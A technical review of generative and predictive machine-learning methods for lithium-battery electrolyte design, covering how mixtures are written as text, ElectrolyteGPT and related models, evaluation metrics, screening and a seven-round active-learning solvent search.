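The ingredients of an electrolyte have no order, but writing them as a line of text gives them one. A mixture of four components can be written in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and a mixture of six in 720. A transformer is sensitive to the order of its tokens, so it may predict different conductivities for two lines that describe the same liquid.

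The simplest remedy is a fixed order. If the salt always comes first, three solvents can still be listed in six orders, and a sorting rule can reduce these to one. Any rule has side effects, though. If solvents are sorted by amount, changing their ratio from 49:51 to 51:49 swaps their places, so two nearly identical liquids get quite different lines. Sorting alphabetically avoids this but makes it awkward to complete a partial recipe. A GPT-type model generates text from left to right, so if a chemist wants to keep a solvent that belongs at the end of the line, the model has to generate the other solvents before it reaches that one.

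As another remedy, the team writes each training recipe in many orders so that the model learns to treat them alike. This takes more computing time, and the model learns the equivalence only approximately, with no guarantee. A generator trained this way also spreads the probability of one liquid over 24 lines and may write the same recipe twice in different orders. Sorting the components before counting how many different recipes it has produced avoids counting these repeats as new.

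The third remedy is a network that can't detect the order at all. Yang and colleagues use this approach in Bamboo-Mixer, a system from ByteDance. It describes each molecule by a list of 64 numbers, and combines the lists with this formula:

Aggr(X, r) = rᵀ · Attention(r ⊙ X)

X is a table with one row per molecule, and r is the list of mole ratios. The network first multiplies each row by its ratio (r ⊙ X). The attention step then adjusts each row based on the others, which lets the model represent interactions between components. Finally, the network adds up the rows, again weighted by the ratios, so the result doesn't depend on the order in which the molecules are listed.

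The guarantee is exact, but the output is a list of 384 numbers instead of text, and nobody can pick out the individual molecules by reading it. Bamboo-Mixer needs another network to convert the list back into molecules and amounts.

### Two formats from spring 2025

Zohair, Sharma and colleagues wrote whole electrolytes as single strings in *Chemical Foundation Model Guided Design of High Ionic Conductivity Electrolyte Formulations* (March 2025), a year before the ElectrolyteGPT paper. Their model, IBM's SMI-TED-IC, predicts conductivity. Each string contains the canonical SMILES and mole fractions of up to six components, with a special separator token between components. Salts and solvents follow the same format. Temperature is not part of the string and is added to the data at a later step.

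The string always has six places for components. When a recipe has fewer than six, the team fills the rest with water at an amount of 0.0. Water is an odd filler for a battery electrolyte, and the model has to learn that a zero means the molecule next to it is not in the recipe. The example recipe would therefore have LiPF6 at 0.087, ethylene carbonate at 0.307, ethyl methyl carbonate at 0.606 and three entries for water at 0.0.

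Zohair and colleagues dealt with the ordering problem by training on all possible orders of the ingredients. They didn't shuffle the test recipes, to keep the evaluation fair, so their test error doesn't show how much a prediction changes when the ingredients are reordered. Running each test recipe in every order and reporting the spread in predictions would have shown this.

Yang and colleagues posted the Bamboo-Mixer paper in April 2025. For generation, they reduce each recipe to a "Bag of Molecules", a list of 64 numbers with a fixed position for each of 62 solvents and 2 salts. The solvent ratios add up to 1, and so do the salt ratios. The example recipe would have 0.34 and 0.66 at the positions of its two solvents, 1 at the position of LiPF6 and 0 everywhere else. The list leaves out the amount of salt because the team fixed it at 10 mole percent, and the temperature at 25 °C, for all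 the generator's training recipes.

| | SMI-TED-IC | Bamboo-Mixer's generator | fLine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a recipe | Line of text | 64 numbers | Line of text |
| Amount of salt | Mole fraction | Fixed at 10 mole percent | Concentration in the line |
| Temperature | Outside the line | Fixed at 25 °C | In the line |
| Molecules not in the database | Possible | Not without a further decoder | Possible |

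The idea of writing an electrolyte as text with amounts predates fLine, which the university presents as the main innovation of the Chicago work. Besides SMI-TED-IC, *Capturing Formulation Design of Battery Electrolytes with Chemical Large Language Model* and *Improving Performance Prediction of Electrolyte Formulations with Transformer-based Molecular Representation Model* had also applied chemical language models to formulations. Bamboo-Mixer generated whole recipes a year before ElectrolyteGPT.

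SMI-TED-IC takes a line as input and returns a number, whereas ElectrolyteGPT can write the line. Zohair and colleagues had suggested that strings of this kind would open the way to inverse design, which means starting from a target property and working back to a recipe. Bamboo-Mixer could already do this, but only with molecules from its list. The generator built by Zhang and colleagues can invent solvents, but it doesn't design the rest of the mixture. ElectrolyteGPT's new contribution is to combine these abilities. Its text notation lets a model spell out a solvent that nobody has made and give its concentration in the same line.

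### Additives as minor solvents

The abstract by Kim and colleagues lists additives among an electrolyte's components, but neither it nor the university's announcement mentions an additive field in fLine. Amanchukwu lists "multiple different salts, multiple different solvents" among what the model can generate, but no additives. fLine most likely treats a liquid additive as a solvent with a small share, and a solid one such as lithium nitrate as a second salt.

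The earlier systems don't separate additives from solvents either. SMI-TED-IC uses one format for every component, and Bamboo-Mixer treats fluoroethylene carbonate as a solvent. This is reasonable because the same compound can be an additive in one recipe and a main solvent in another. With a separate field for additives, someone would have to decide which role each compound plays, which its amount already indicates.

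The amounts do have to be precise enough to record small quantities of additives. *Closed-loop discovery of fluorinated electrolyte additives for high-voltage lithium-metal batteries* (2026) describes pouch cells with 3% of one additive or 1% of another by weight. The high-flash-point study used even less, 0.2% of a compound that removes traces of water. Its table lists the additive only in a footnote and gives the solvent ratio as 79.8 to 20, which adds up to 99.8. A program that adjusted the ratio to total 100 would remove the only sign of the additive in the main table.

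Text may handle additives better than Bamboo-Mixer's method does. That network multiplies each molecule's numbers by its ratio, so an additive at 1% enters at a hundredth of its full strength. This suits conductivity, which barely changes when 1% of a similar liquid is added, but works less well for CE, because a small amount of additive can transform the film on the electrode. In a line of text, an additive takes up as many tokens as a main solvent of the same length, and the model can learn how much weight to give it.

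Even with a notation that can express additives, ElectrolyteGPT can learn to use them only if enough of its training recipes contain them. Zohair and colleagues' format could express additives, but they kept every solvent above 10% when generating recipes to screen, which ruled out additives in the usual sense.

### Does it work for other mixtures?

Amanchukwu says that fLine is "useful for mixtures in general". Yang and colleagues make a similar claim for their method and list fuels, alloys, polymer blends and ionic liquids, among other things. The claim holds up best for liquids made from a modest number of known small molecules, such as solvent blends and simple fuels, because structures, ratios and a temperature describe them well. A chemist could write these in fLine with few changes.

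Ionic liquids are a harder case, although SMILES can describe the small ions they are made of. One electrolyte in the high-flash-point study is a lithium salt dissolved in an ionic liquid, so the solvent is itself a salt. A notation that gives salts a concentration and solvents a ratio needs a rule for such a component. SMI-TED-IC doesn't need one because it uses mole fractions for every component.

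For polymers, the notation would need another field as well as a new rule. A polymer sample contains chains of many lengths, which affect how it flows, and SMILES can describe the repeating unit but not the spread of lengths. An alloy has no molecules for SMILES to describe, and its strength depends on how the manufacturer heated and cooled it. Many medicines and paints also depend on particle size and the order of mixing, as well as their ingredients. The university says the team could adapt fLine to chemical languages other than SMILES, which would help with describing polymers but not manufacturing processes.

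Even for electrolytes, a valid line may describe a mixture that can't be made. *Predicted room temperature electrical conductivity of molecular mixtures* lists predictions for 11,340 combinations of solvents and salts, but notes that its model ignores whether the salt dissolves. fLine has the same limitation, because a line can specify a salt concentration of 1 M even when the solvent dissolves far less.

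## Generating solvents and recipes to meet property targets

A GPT-type model generates a line of chemical notation one token at a time, as a chatbot generates a sentence. Given the target property values, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and samples one according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the line and repeats the process until it samples a token that marks the end of the line.

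### The probability of a line

The probability that the model writes a particular line x under targets c is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(x | c) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. Training on real lines with their known property values raises the probability the model assigns to those lines, so the model learns which tokens tend to accompany which values. The formula doesn't include a test of whether a finished electrolyte has the property.

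The numbers in the following example are made up. Suppose a model is generating a solvent and has written `COCC` so far, the start of many ethers. Its target is the conductivity the solvent should reach with a standard amount of salt.

| Next token | Target of 2 mS/cm | Target of 10 mS/cm |
|---|---|---|
| O (another ether oxygen) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| F (a fluorine) | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.25 |

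The higher target changes the odds of oxygen over fluorine from 1:1 to 4:1. This shift is in the right direction because fluorine tends to make a solvent bind lithium less strongly and to lower the conductivity.

To finish 1,2-dimethoxyethane, `COCCOC`, the model must generate the O, then a carbon, then the end marker. Suppose the carbon has a probability of 0.9 under both targets, while the end marker has a probability of 0.5 under the low target and 0.7 under the high one. The chance of this ending then rises from 0.18 to 0.38. The fluorinated ether `COCCF` needs only the F and the end marker. If the end marker has a probability of 0.8 under both targets, the chance of this ending falls from 0.32 to 0.12.

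So even with the high target, about one in eight lines that start this way would be the fluorinated ether. A target makes some outputs more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The model card for *MolForge*, a separate molecule generator, warns that its targets only "nudge generation toward a value" and recommends generating more candidates than needed and filtering them.

The sampling temperature, a setting unrelated to the electrolyte's temperature, controls how random the model's picks are. The software divides the model's raw scores by this number before turning them into probabilities. At a setting of 1, the odds of oxygen over fluorine in the example stay at 4:1. At 2 they shrink to 2:1, and at 0.5 they grow to 16:1. Raising the setting therefore gives fewer of the most likely answers, more variety and more mistakes.

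Akash and Das (2026), in *PolyGPT*, measured this effect in a similar model for polymer electrolytes, solids in which long-chain molecules replace the liquid solvent. Raising the setting from 1.0 to 1.2 increased the share of attempts that gave a new and distinct polymer from 45% to 55%, while the share of chemically valid lines fell only from 99.3% to 98.0%.

### Solvents, formulations and targets in ElectrolyteGPT

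ElectrolyteGPT can generate a solvent or a complete formulation to meet targets for conductivity, viscosity, oxidative stability, Coulombic efficiency (CE) and other properties, which Kim and colleagues do not name in their abstract. They say the candidates can satisfy the desired properties "simultaneously", so a user can evidently set several targets at once.

Formulations are harder to generate than solvents because their lines are longer. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the line, a 10-token solvent would come out intact 99% of the time and an 80-token formulation 92% of the time. The amounts in a formulation must also be right, and a line with a wrong digit in the salt concentration is still readable.

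Neither the abstract nor the university's announcement states the model's size, how it takes in targets, how many candidates it generated or how it scored on standard tests. Amanchukwu told the University of Chicago that the team had worked with "limited parameters" and would like to make the models "bigger and better". If "parameters" means the adjustable numbers in the network, ElectrolyteGPT is probably small. Small models can be enough for this kind of text. PolyGPT, for example, has 38.3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 388 tokens, and could run on an ordinary laptop.

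The announcement says the team first trained the model on its curated data, so that it "only knows about electrolytes", and then trained it to meet property targets. Taken literally, this means the team skipped the common practice of pretraining a model on a large general collection of molecules and then fine-tuning it on a small specialised one. In *De novo design of polymer electrolytes using GPT-based and diffusion-based generative models*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2024) found that pretraining improved their generators' performance with limited data and made the outputs more diverse.

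Pretraining also has a drawback. MolForge was trained on millions of molecules, most of them from a catalogue of purchasable compounds, and according to its model card, very small electrolyte molecules such as ethylene carbonate are at the edge of the range it generates. The Chicago approach avoids this problem, but its model has to learn both the grammar of the notation and the chemistry from a small dataset.

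Missing values are another difficulty. Many electrolytes with a measured conductivity have no measured CE, and the model must not treat a blank as a zero. Akash and Das pair each of nine property values with an indicator that shows whether the value is present. The network combines these 18 numbers into a single list and uses it along with the tokens. A user can then set one target, several or none. Alternatively, a designer could write the targets as text at the start of the line and leave out the unknown ones.

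### Validity, uniqueness and novelty

Researchers usually judge a generator by three fractions, which have slightly different definitions from one paper to another. A common set is:

validity = valid lines / all generated lines

uniqueness = different valid candidates / valid lines

novelty = different valid candidates absent from the training data / different valid candidates

If a model generates 1,000 lines and 950 are valid, its validity is 95%. If 760 of the valid lines are distinct, its uniqueness is 80%, and if 570 of the distinct lines are new, its novelty is 75%. Those 570 lines are only 57% of the original 1,000.

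Validity only requires a line to follow the rules of the notation and of chemical bonding, so that no carbon atom has five bonds. If the model in the earlier example had stopped one token early, it would have written `COCCO`. This is a valid line for 2-methoxyethanol, which has a hydroxyl group that reacts with lithium metal.

MolForge has a validity of 100%, a uniqueness of 99.8% and a novelty of 99.5% over 5,000 samples. Its model card describes it as competitive with ElectrolyteGPT on such measures, and better on several, but does not include ElectrolyteGPT's scores. Even with those scores, the comparison would mean little for batteries. MolForge's perfect validity comes from its use of SELFIES, a notation in which essentially every string translates into a valid molecule. Its eleven targets are quantities that software can calculate from a structure, such as molecular weight and the number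 of rings, and none is a battery property.

Good scores are harder to maintain when a user sets targets. Akash and Das asked PolyGPT for polymers with a glass-transition temperature of −27 °C. Below this temperature a polymer becomes stiff and glassy, so a low value usually helps ions move. The researchers made 30,000 attempts with this target alone and another 30,000 with an added setting that steers the model towards known types of polymer electrolyte.

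| Outputs remaining | Target alone | Target and electrolyte setting |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 29,774 | 29,849 |
| And within 50 °C of the target | 25,768 | 26,174 |
| And different from one another | 24,705 | 9,693 |
| And absent from the training data | 17,970 | 5,912 |

The electrolyte setting slightly raised validity and lowered the average error from 27.0 °C to 26.1 °C. But it produced two thirds fewer new polymers near the target, because the model kept generating the same ones. The setting would look like an improvement if judged only by validity and error.

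Uniqueness also depends on the number of lines generated. With both the target and the electrolyte setting, it averaged 58% within batches of 10,000 but was 39% when Akash and Das pooled three batches. Two models' uniqueness rates are therefore comparable only if both models generated the same number of lines.

Almost any random formulation is new because there are so many possibilities. Yang and colleagues at ByteDance calculated that choosing eight ingredients from a list of 100, with amounts set in steps of 5%, allows about 1.65 × 10¹⁷ recipes. Even a trivial change counts as novel: if the training data contain two solvents at 34:66, the same pair at 33:67 is a new formulation. It is more informative to ignore the amounts and count the new combinations of ingredients, then the new ingredients.

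### Who checks the outputs

Measuring thousands of generated electrolytes is impractical, so researchers usually estimate their properties with a predictor. They can then report the average error and whether the predicted properties change with the target. When Akash and Das raised the requested glass-transition temperature by 123.5 °C, the average prediction rose by 116.2 °C, although predictions for individual polymers differed from their targets by 31 to 42 °C on average. For one electronic property, the average prediction changed by only 57% of the requested amount.

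Some of these predictors also supplied values for PolyGPT's training data, as Akash and Das acknowledge, so the agreement is partly circular. Suppose a predictor overestimates the conductivity of fluorinated ethers by 2 mS/cm, and a team uses it to fill gaps in its training data. A generator trained on those data will associate the ethers with 10 mS/cm when they reach only 8. Given a target of 10, it generates fluorinated ethers, and the predictor also gives 10, so the error goes unnoticed until someone measures their conductivity.

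A separately built predictor is less useful for checking a generator if both learned from the same published measurements, because they have the same gaps. The Chicago laboratory's earlier predictors would be a natural check on ElectrolyteGPT, but they probably share much of its data, and they did poorly on unfamiliar molecules.

Picking the candidates with the best predicted values tends to select those the model has overestimated. If 1,000 electrolytes all had a true CE of 99%, and a predictor were as imprecise as the Stanford team's CE model, with errors that follow a bell curve, the highest of the 1,000 estimates would typically be about 99.99%. A chemist who picked that electrolyte would think it suitable for an anode-free cell, even though it is no better than the others.

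A predictor can also give different answers for the same substance. Akash and Das found that the predicted glass-transition temperatures differed by 22.5 °C between two descriptions of what appears to be one polymer. That difference is not much smaller than an average error of 26 °C.

Simulation gives stronger, more independent evidence than an estimate from a network that had learned from similar polymers. Yang, Ye and colleagues simulated 46 generated polymers atom by atom, and 17 conducted ions better than the polymers in the team's database. That database, which covers 6,024 polymers according to the preprint *De novo Design of Polymer Electrolytes with High Conductivity* (2023), also holds simulated values, so any flaw in the simulation method would affect both sides of the comparison. Kim and colleagues went further and measured some of their outputs in the laboratory.

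### Targets that conflict or exceed the data

Imagine four electrolytes with these properties:

| Electrolyte | Conductivity (mS/cm) | CE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 98.5% |
| B | 8 | 99.3% |
| C | 4 | 99.6% |
| D | 6 | 99.0% |

B is better than D in both properties, so there is no reason to choose D. Switching among A, B and C improves one property only by worsening the other. Electrolytes like these three form the trade-off, or Pareto, frontier. A request for 7 mS/cm and 99.2% lies inside the frontier, since B already does better, while a request for 12 mS/cm and 99.6% lies well beyond it.

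A GPT-type model will generate a line for either request, because it has no standard output that means "impossible". For the second request, it might generate something like A or C, each of which meets one target and misses the other, or a compromise that misses both. Software can flag the failure afterwards, but its reliability is limited by the predictor's.

The ByteDance team found a trade-off of this kind between conductivity and the anion ratio in more than 100,000 simulated electrolytes. The anion ratio is the share of negative ions among the negative ions and solvent molecules directly around a lithium ion. A lithium ion surrounded by two of each has a ratio of 0.5. The team uses the ratio as a rough stand-in for how well lithium metal cycles. Its generator takes target values for both properties and searches for a compromise among known ingredients.

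Targets can be hard to meet together even when they are compatible. If a model meets each of four targets 70% of the time, and the successes are independent, it meets all four 24% of the time. Akash and Das tested PolyGPT on sets of targets from real training records, so a polymer with each combination already existed. PolyGPT met two targets at once in 49–58% of attempts and five in 8–16%. Judging Kim's claim that ElectrolyteGPT's candidates satisfy the desired properties "simultaneously" requires the share of outputs that meet every target, not a separate score for each.

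Chemistry allows electrolytes better than those on the known frontier, but the model has no examples of them. PolyGPT did badly in a region where it also lacked examples. When Akash and Das requested a glass-transition temperature of 287 °C with the electrolyte setting on, the average error was 159 °C, compared with 31 °C without the setting. No electrolyte polymer in the training data had a recorded value within 50 °C of that target. The model did well at a target of −27 °C, where 1,728 of the 5,808 groups of electrolyte polymers in the training data had values within 25 °C of the target.

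Combinations of structural requests failed in a similar way. PolyGPT included a polyphosphazene, a type of chain built on phosphorus and nitrogen, in 99.7% of attempts with the electrolyte setting off, but in none with it on. Only one group of electrolyte polymers in the training data contained polyphosphazenes.

Despite these failures, a generator can sometimes go beyond its data. The 17 polymers from Yang, Ye and colleagues did so in simulation, and some had twice the conductivity of existing ones. Khajeh, Lei and colleagues (2025) report that another GPT-type model generated polymers with a higher average conductivity than the original training set. This is a weaker result, because a model could raise the average by imitating the better half of its examples.

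A practical way to test whether the outputs still respond to a target is to raise it in small steps and plot the measured or predicted values against it. They are responding as long as the curve climbs. If the curve flattens at a Coulombic efficiency of 99.5%, a request for 99.9% will only produce more electrolytes with about 99.5%.

### From raw output to a shortlist

The filters that need the least compute usually run first. Software discards invalid lines, converts each molecule to its canonical spelling, sorts the ingredients and removes duplicates. *Accelerating Electrolyte Discovery Using Generative Models and Molecular Dynamics Simulations* generated candidate solvents for three purposes (general use, high voltage and low temperature) and filtered them by validity, uniqueness and novelty before running any compute-intensive physics calculations.

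The next step is to remove candidates that make no chemical sense, such as solvents with hydroxyl groups. Formulations need further checks, because sound ingredients can still make a bad mixture. In *Integrating Molecular Dynamics and Machine Learning for Solvation‐Guided Electrolyte Optimization*, four of the 11 electrolytes froze or separated. The model also treated the properties of a mixture as freely adjustable, but the researchers had only five salts and eight solvents to combine, so some recipes were outside the model's ideal range even before they were mixed.

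If nobody sells a solvent, chemists must also be able to make it. Retrosynthesis software starts from the target molecule and works back to simpler starting materials. It usually learns from collections of known reactions in which battery solvents are poorly represented. *Uni-Electrolyte* (2024), which describes a platform for designing electrolyte molecules, compares two such programs on 100 electrolyte molecules. The established program, Askcos, recalled 8 of them, and the newer G2GT recalled 17. The team then retrained G2GT with 1,500 extra reactions whose products resemble common electrolyte molecules. Without that kind of retraining, a failed search is weak evidence that a chemist could not make the solvent.

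New formulations are usually cheaper to test than new solvents. A recipe made from commercial ingredients takes an afternoon to mix, while a new solvent may take weeks to synthesise and purify, and has no catalogue price for comparison. A laboratory with a fixed budget can therefore test many more recipes than solvents, which may bias its shortlist towards familiar chemistry even if the generator proposes less familiar candidates.

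People usually make the final choice of what to test. In *Closed-loop discovery of fluorinated electrolyte additives for high-voltage lithium-metal batteries*, five general-purpose language models score a library of molecules and nominate candidates. Experts then rank the pooled candidates without knowing which model nominated them, and the team tests those it can buy. This prevents the experts from favouring a particular model, but it doesn't show how much the models contributed, because good experts could pick a few effective additives from a mediocre list.

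The same question applies to ElectrolyteGPT. The model deserves most of the credit if the team synthesised the first ten candidates it generated, but less if the team's chemists picked ten out of ten thousand. Neither the abstract nor the announcement gives the number of candidates generated or synthesised, or explains how the team chose among them.

### Invention and copying

The usual way to detect copying is to find each output's nearest neighbour in the training data, for example with the Tanimoto coefficient. Average similarity to the whole training set can be misleading. With the electrolyte setting on, PolyGPT's outputs had a lower average similarity to the training polymers (0.066 instead of 0.160), but many still closely resembled at least one training polymer. The average fell because electrolyte polymers differ from most of the training data, not because the outputs were more novel.

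The nearest-neighbour score can also miss important differences between molecules. Diglyme and tetraglyme are common ether solvents that differ only in how many times one unit repeats. Both contain the same small fragments, so a typical fingerprint gives them a similarity of 1, although tetraglyme is about three times as viscous. A chemist should look at the closest pairs as well as the scores.

Longer training can encourage copying. After 10,000 training steps, 69% of PolyGPT's unguided attempts gave distinct polymers absent from the training data. After 43,000 steps, only 44% did, even though the model predicted held-out lines better. Akash and Das note that a match does not prove memorisation, because the model may never have processed that record. Still, prediction error alone is not enough to decide when to stop training if the goal is new molecules.

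Generating candidates absent from the training data is also a modest achievement if random recombination does as well, which makes it a fair baseline. For solvents, software cuts the training molecules into fragments and joins them at random. For formulations, it randomly draws salts, solvents and amounts from different training recipes. The generated and random candidates then go through the same filters. If 3,000 of 10,000 generated recipes pass and only 300 of 10,000 random ones do, the model has learned something useful about what makes a good recipe. If the two numbers are close, the quality of the recipes that pass is mostly due to the filters, not the model.

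Rediscovery is a stricter test. Researchers remove some successful electrolytes from the training data, or everything published after a certain year, and check whether the model still generates what was removed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their solvent generator could rediscover fluorinated and phosphorus-containing compounds. Success is good evidence that a model can find useful molecules on its own, provided that the training data also excluded closely similar molecules.

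Kim told the university that generative AI can explore "unmapped" areas of chemistry and produce molecules that nobody has made. Amanchukwu was more restrained, saying that the model's compositions can "mimic what some of the best scientists have done". The two statements are compatible because he was talking about performance. A new solvent can still follow a familiar design, such as an ether with fluorine in a slightly different place.

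In 2025, Dailing reported, Amanchukwu compared the stages of this research to predicting whether a listener will like a song, putting together a playlist and writing the music itself. Generating a recipe from known ingredients is closest to making the playlist, and generating a new solvent is closest to writing a song. ElectrolyteGPT can do both, but the university still calls "truly generative electrolyte AI" the ultimate goal. The best evidence for Kim's "unmapped" chemistry would be a generated solvent that performs well in a cell and isn't closely related to any in the training data.

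## Choosing between generating, screening and active learning

In screening, a model predicts a property for every candidate electrolyte on a list, and chemists test those with the best predictions. In active learning, chemists test a small batch, retrain the model on the results and use it to choose the next batch. A generative model such as ElectrolyteGPT generates candidates, which need not come from a list. The best choice depends on how much data exists for the target property and how many syntheses and cell tests the laboratory can run.

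### Screening recipes by conductivity

IBM's SMI-TED-IC predicts conductivity from a whole electrolyte written as a line of text. Zohair and colleagues started with a network pretrained on 91 million molecules and fine-tuned it on 13,666 measured conductivities, which cover 15 salts and 51 solvents. Its typical error on held-out data was 0.109 in the base-10 logarithm of the conductivity. For an electrolyte with a true conductivity of 10 mS/cm, that corresponds to a prediction between about 7.8 and 12.8 mS/cm. The team picked the held-out recipes at random, so the error is likely to be larger for unfamiliar chemistry.

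Software randomly combined ingredients available in the laboratory into 100,000 recipes for the model to rank. Each had one salt, at 5–15 mole percent, and up to five solvents. The model predicted that 3,351 of them would exceed 10 mS/cm at 20 °C, roughly the conductivity of a standard lithium-ion electrolyte. The team mixed 16 of these, choosing those with the highest predicted conductivity from several salt families, and 7 exceeded 10 mS/cm.

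That is a success rate of 44%. The model estimates that only about 3% of random recipes would pass, so the ranking seems to have helped a great deal, although the team didn't mix a random batch for comparison. The model predicted that all 16 would exceed the threshold, but more than half fell short.

Zohair and colleagues measure each gain against the best published recipe with the same salt. Their best electrolyte with LiFSI reached 19.14 mS/cm, an improvement of 82%. The model had predicted only 10.52 mS/cm, so it picked a good recipe but badly underestimated its conductivity. With LiDFOB, a salt that contains boron, the improvement was 172%, but the training data had only two LiDFOB recipes to beat, both with the same single solvent. With LiPF6, which chemists have optimised for 30 years, the best new recipe only matched the best published one.

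High conductivity doesn't make these mixtures suitable for lithium metal. The LiFSI recipe contains propionitrile, a nitrile. In *Active learning accelerates electrolyte solvent screening for anode-free lithium metal batteries*, Ma, Kumar and colleagues (2025) removed all nitriles from their search because nitriles react with lithium metal. Zohair and colleagues measured conductivity but built no cells, so their method would need a second model, or a chemist, to catch this kind of problem.

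Screening by Coulombic efficiency (CE) is closer to what a lithium metal battery needs. HELENA, a 2025 model that predicts CE, led to several electrolytes with a CE above 99.5% in tests. An anode-free cell with a CE of exactly 99.5% would fall to 80% of its capacity after about 44 cycles. At 99.70%, the Stanford team's best result, this would take about 74 cycles. The review *Uncovering battery electrochemical mechanisms by artificial intelligence* calls that result promising but in need of further external validation.

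### Seven rounds of active learning in Chicago

Ma and Kumar, who also co-wrote ElectrolyteGPT, led the Chicago laboratory's active-learning study. The team began with about 135 million molecules from public databases and removed those with reactive groups or a molecular weight above 500. It kept alcohols by replacing their reactive hydrogen with a methyl group, which turns them into ethers. This left about 4.8 million molecules, and the team cut these to 3.8 million by removing those that looked very hard to synthesise. It then predicted the conductivity of each remaining molecule with three salts and kept roughly the top 333,000 for each salt. This gave a million electrolytes but only 388,013 different solvents, and the team tested the new solvents only with LiFSI.

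The starting data came from 58 anode-free cells that the laboratory had cycled for earlier projects. Because of repeats and changes in the salt, these cells covered only 26 solvents, mostly ethers. The target was the capacity a cell delivered at its 20th cycle, divided by the full capacity of its positive electrode. A cell can score poorly by losing a lot of lithium at the start or a little in every cycle.

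Ma and colleagues used Gaussian processes, models that estimate a solvent's performance from the results of similar solvents. Each estimate comes with an uncertainty, which is larger for solvents unlike any tested so far. The team averaged four versions of the model, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. On the starting data, the average had a typical error of 0.16, on a scale where 1 is full capacity, compared with 0.21 for a random forest, the best of four common alternatives.

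The team ranked the candidates by expected improvement:

EI = (μ − f* − ξ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f* − ξ) / σ

Here μ is the predicted result, σ is its uncertainty, f* is the highest value the model gives any electrolyte already tested, and ξ is a small margin set at 0.01. Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the height of the standard normal curve at z. The first term favors electrolytes with high predictions, and the second favors those with uncertain predictions.

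Suppose the best value so far is 0.80. Solvent A resembles known solvents and has a predicted value of 0.75 ± 0.05. Solvent B is unfamiliar, with a predicted value of 0.60 ± 0.30. The formula gives about 0.003 for A and 0.043 for B, so B ranks far higher despite its lower prediction. B is more likely to turn out much better than expected, and testing it would also give the model more new information.

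In the first six rounds, chemists went down the ranking, buying solvents that cost less than $1,000 per gram and could arrive within two weeks. They usually had to search the top 5,000 candidates to find about ten such solvents. They mixed each with LiFSI, normally at 1 mole per litre, and tested it in two coin cells with a copper collector and a lithium iron phosphate positive electrode, which has a full capacity of 150 milliampere-hours per gram (mAh/g).

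| Round | Solvents tested | Best solvent | Capacity at cycle 20, average of two cells (mAh/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Methyl 1-methylcyclopentanecarboxylate | 0.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 3,3,3-trifluoropropanal dimethyl acetal | 66.6 |
| 3 | 7 | Diethylene glycol methyl 2,2,3,3-tetrafluoropropyl ether | 82.4 |
| 4 | 9 | Butyl methyl ether | 95.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,3-dimethoxypropane | 112.0 |
| 6 | 11 | Cyclopentyl methyl ether | 124.1 |
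| 7 | 9 | 3-methoxypropyl 2,2,3,3-tetrafluoropropyl ether | 123.5 |

The first round tried eight of the solvents the model was most uncertain about, such as amines. Six didn't dissolve enough salt, and the other two gave almost no capacity. The chemists also entered zeros for seven suggestions they hadn't tested. One was a solid, and they expected the other six not to dissolve the salt.

In the second round, the model's suggestions moved back towards familiar chemistry, and the first cells worked. The results were noisy, as two cells with methyl propyl ether gave 67.8 and 37.2 mAh/g. The third round had the most varied solvents, including an amine and a sulfonamide, but the good results again came from ethers. From the fourth round, ethers increasingly dominated the suggestions. Every chlorinated solvent tested had failed by the end of the fifth round, so the chemists stopped testing them.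 The model still suggested some uncertain candidates from families that had already done badly.

In the seventh round, only three of the top 5,000 candidates were for sale. The team bought these and switched to "greedy" selection, which ranks solvents by predicted performance and ignores uncertainty. Chemists synthesised six more solvents. Four of these performed well, as did one of the three bought solvents. Greedy selection makes sense at the end of a search, when no later round can benefit from exploration. If the team had used it from the start, they would probably have stayed close to the 26 solvents they already knew.

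After testing 65 solvents, the team had seven good ones, all ethers, and studied four in detail. Dailing reported that the four "rival state-of-the-art electrolytes in performance." The team compared them with F5DEE, a leading fluorinated ether, in the laboratory's own cells.

The progress was smaller than the table suggests, because the search began below the best result in the starting data. One fluorinated ether in that data had already given 122.5 mAh/g in one cell and 103.7 in another, an average of 113. The new record of 124.1 is about 10% above that average. The best solvent of the seventh round differs from that ether only in having one more carbon atom between its two oxygens.

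A capacity of 124.1 mAh/g is 83% of the maximum. Spread evenly over 20 cycles, the loss corresponds to an average CE of about 99.1%. CE was probably higher in later cycles, given the usual first-cycle losses.

Optimising for one target also led to lower conductivity. The four solvents had conductivities of 0.67 to 3.5 mS/cm, compared with 5.0 mS/cm for F5DEE at a slightly higher salt concentration. Two of them fell below 0.8 mS/cm, the minimum predicted conductivity for entering the pool.

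### The referees' objections

The published peer-review file of *Active learning accelerates electrolyte solvent screening for anode-free lithium metal batteries* contains the team's exchange with three referees. The most persistent criticism concerned the starting data, in which 13 of the 58 cells had a positive electrode of nickel, manganese and cobalt oxides instead of lithium iron phosphate. One referee pointed out that such cells degrade differently, especially at high voltage, and asked the team to rebuild the model without them.

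The team first defended the mixture as a way to get more data, then reran the analysis without the 13 cells, as the referee had asked. The model's error on solvents from a later round barely changed, from 0.256 to 0.261, and the team counted the same seven good solvents. This is good evidence that the 13 cells had little effect on the predictions. It is weaker evidence that a search without them would have chosen the same solvents to test, because the rerun appears to have used the results of the original tests.

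The size of the error matters more than the change, because an error of 0.26 equals 38 mAh/g, far more than the differences among the best solvents. The chemists could use the model to focus on ethers, but it was hardly accurate enough to distinguish a good ether from an excellent one.

The same referee objected to using data from projects with other purposes and called the authors' explanation "not a reasonable excuse". The authors replied that keeping only cells tested under the standard conditions would leave 31 data points, and that all 58 came from one laboratory with the same cell design and cycling protocol. Given how much results vary between laboratories, their argument seems stronger. The referee had a better case about the solvents that the first version called only "nonfluorinated ether A" and the like. The authors eventually disclosed all the structures.

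When asked how reproducible the data were, the authors reported standard deviations of 5.6% across three repeats of one electrolyte and 8.9% across four repeats of another. The improvement over the best starting solvent is therefore not much larger than the normal variation between cells.

Another referee suggested testing more families of solvents. Amides made up about 40% of the pool, but the team hadn't tested any because few were affordable. The team bought two for its reply, and cells made with either one lost almost all their capacity after the first cycle. These results make the model's preference for ethers look less like merely a product of the starting data, though two failures can't rule out a whole family.

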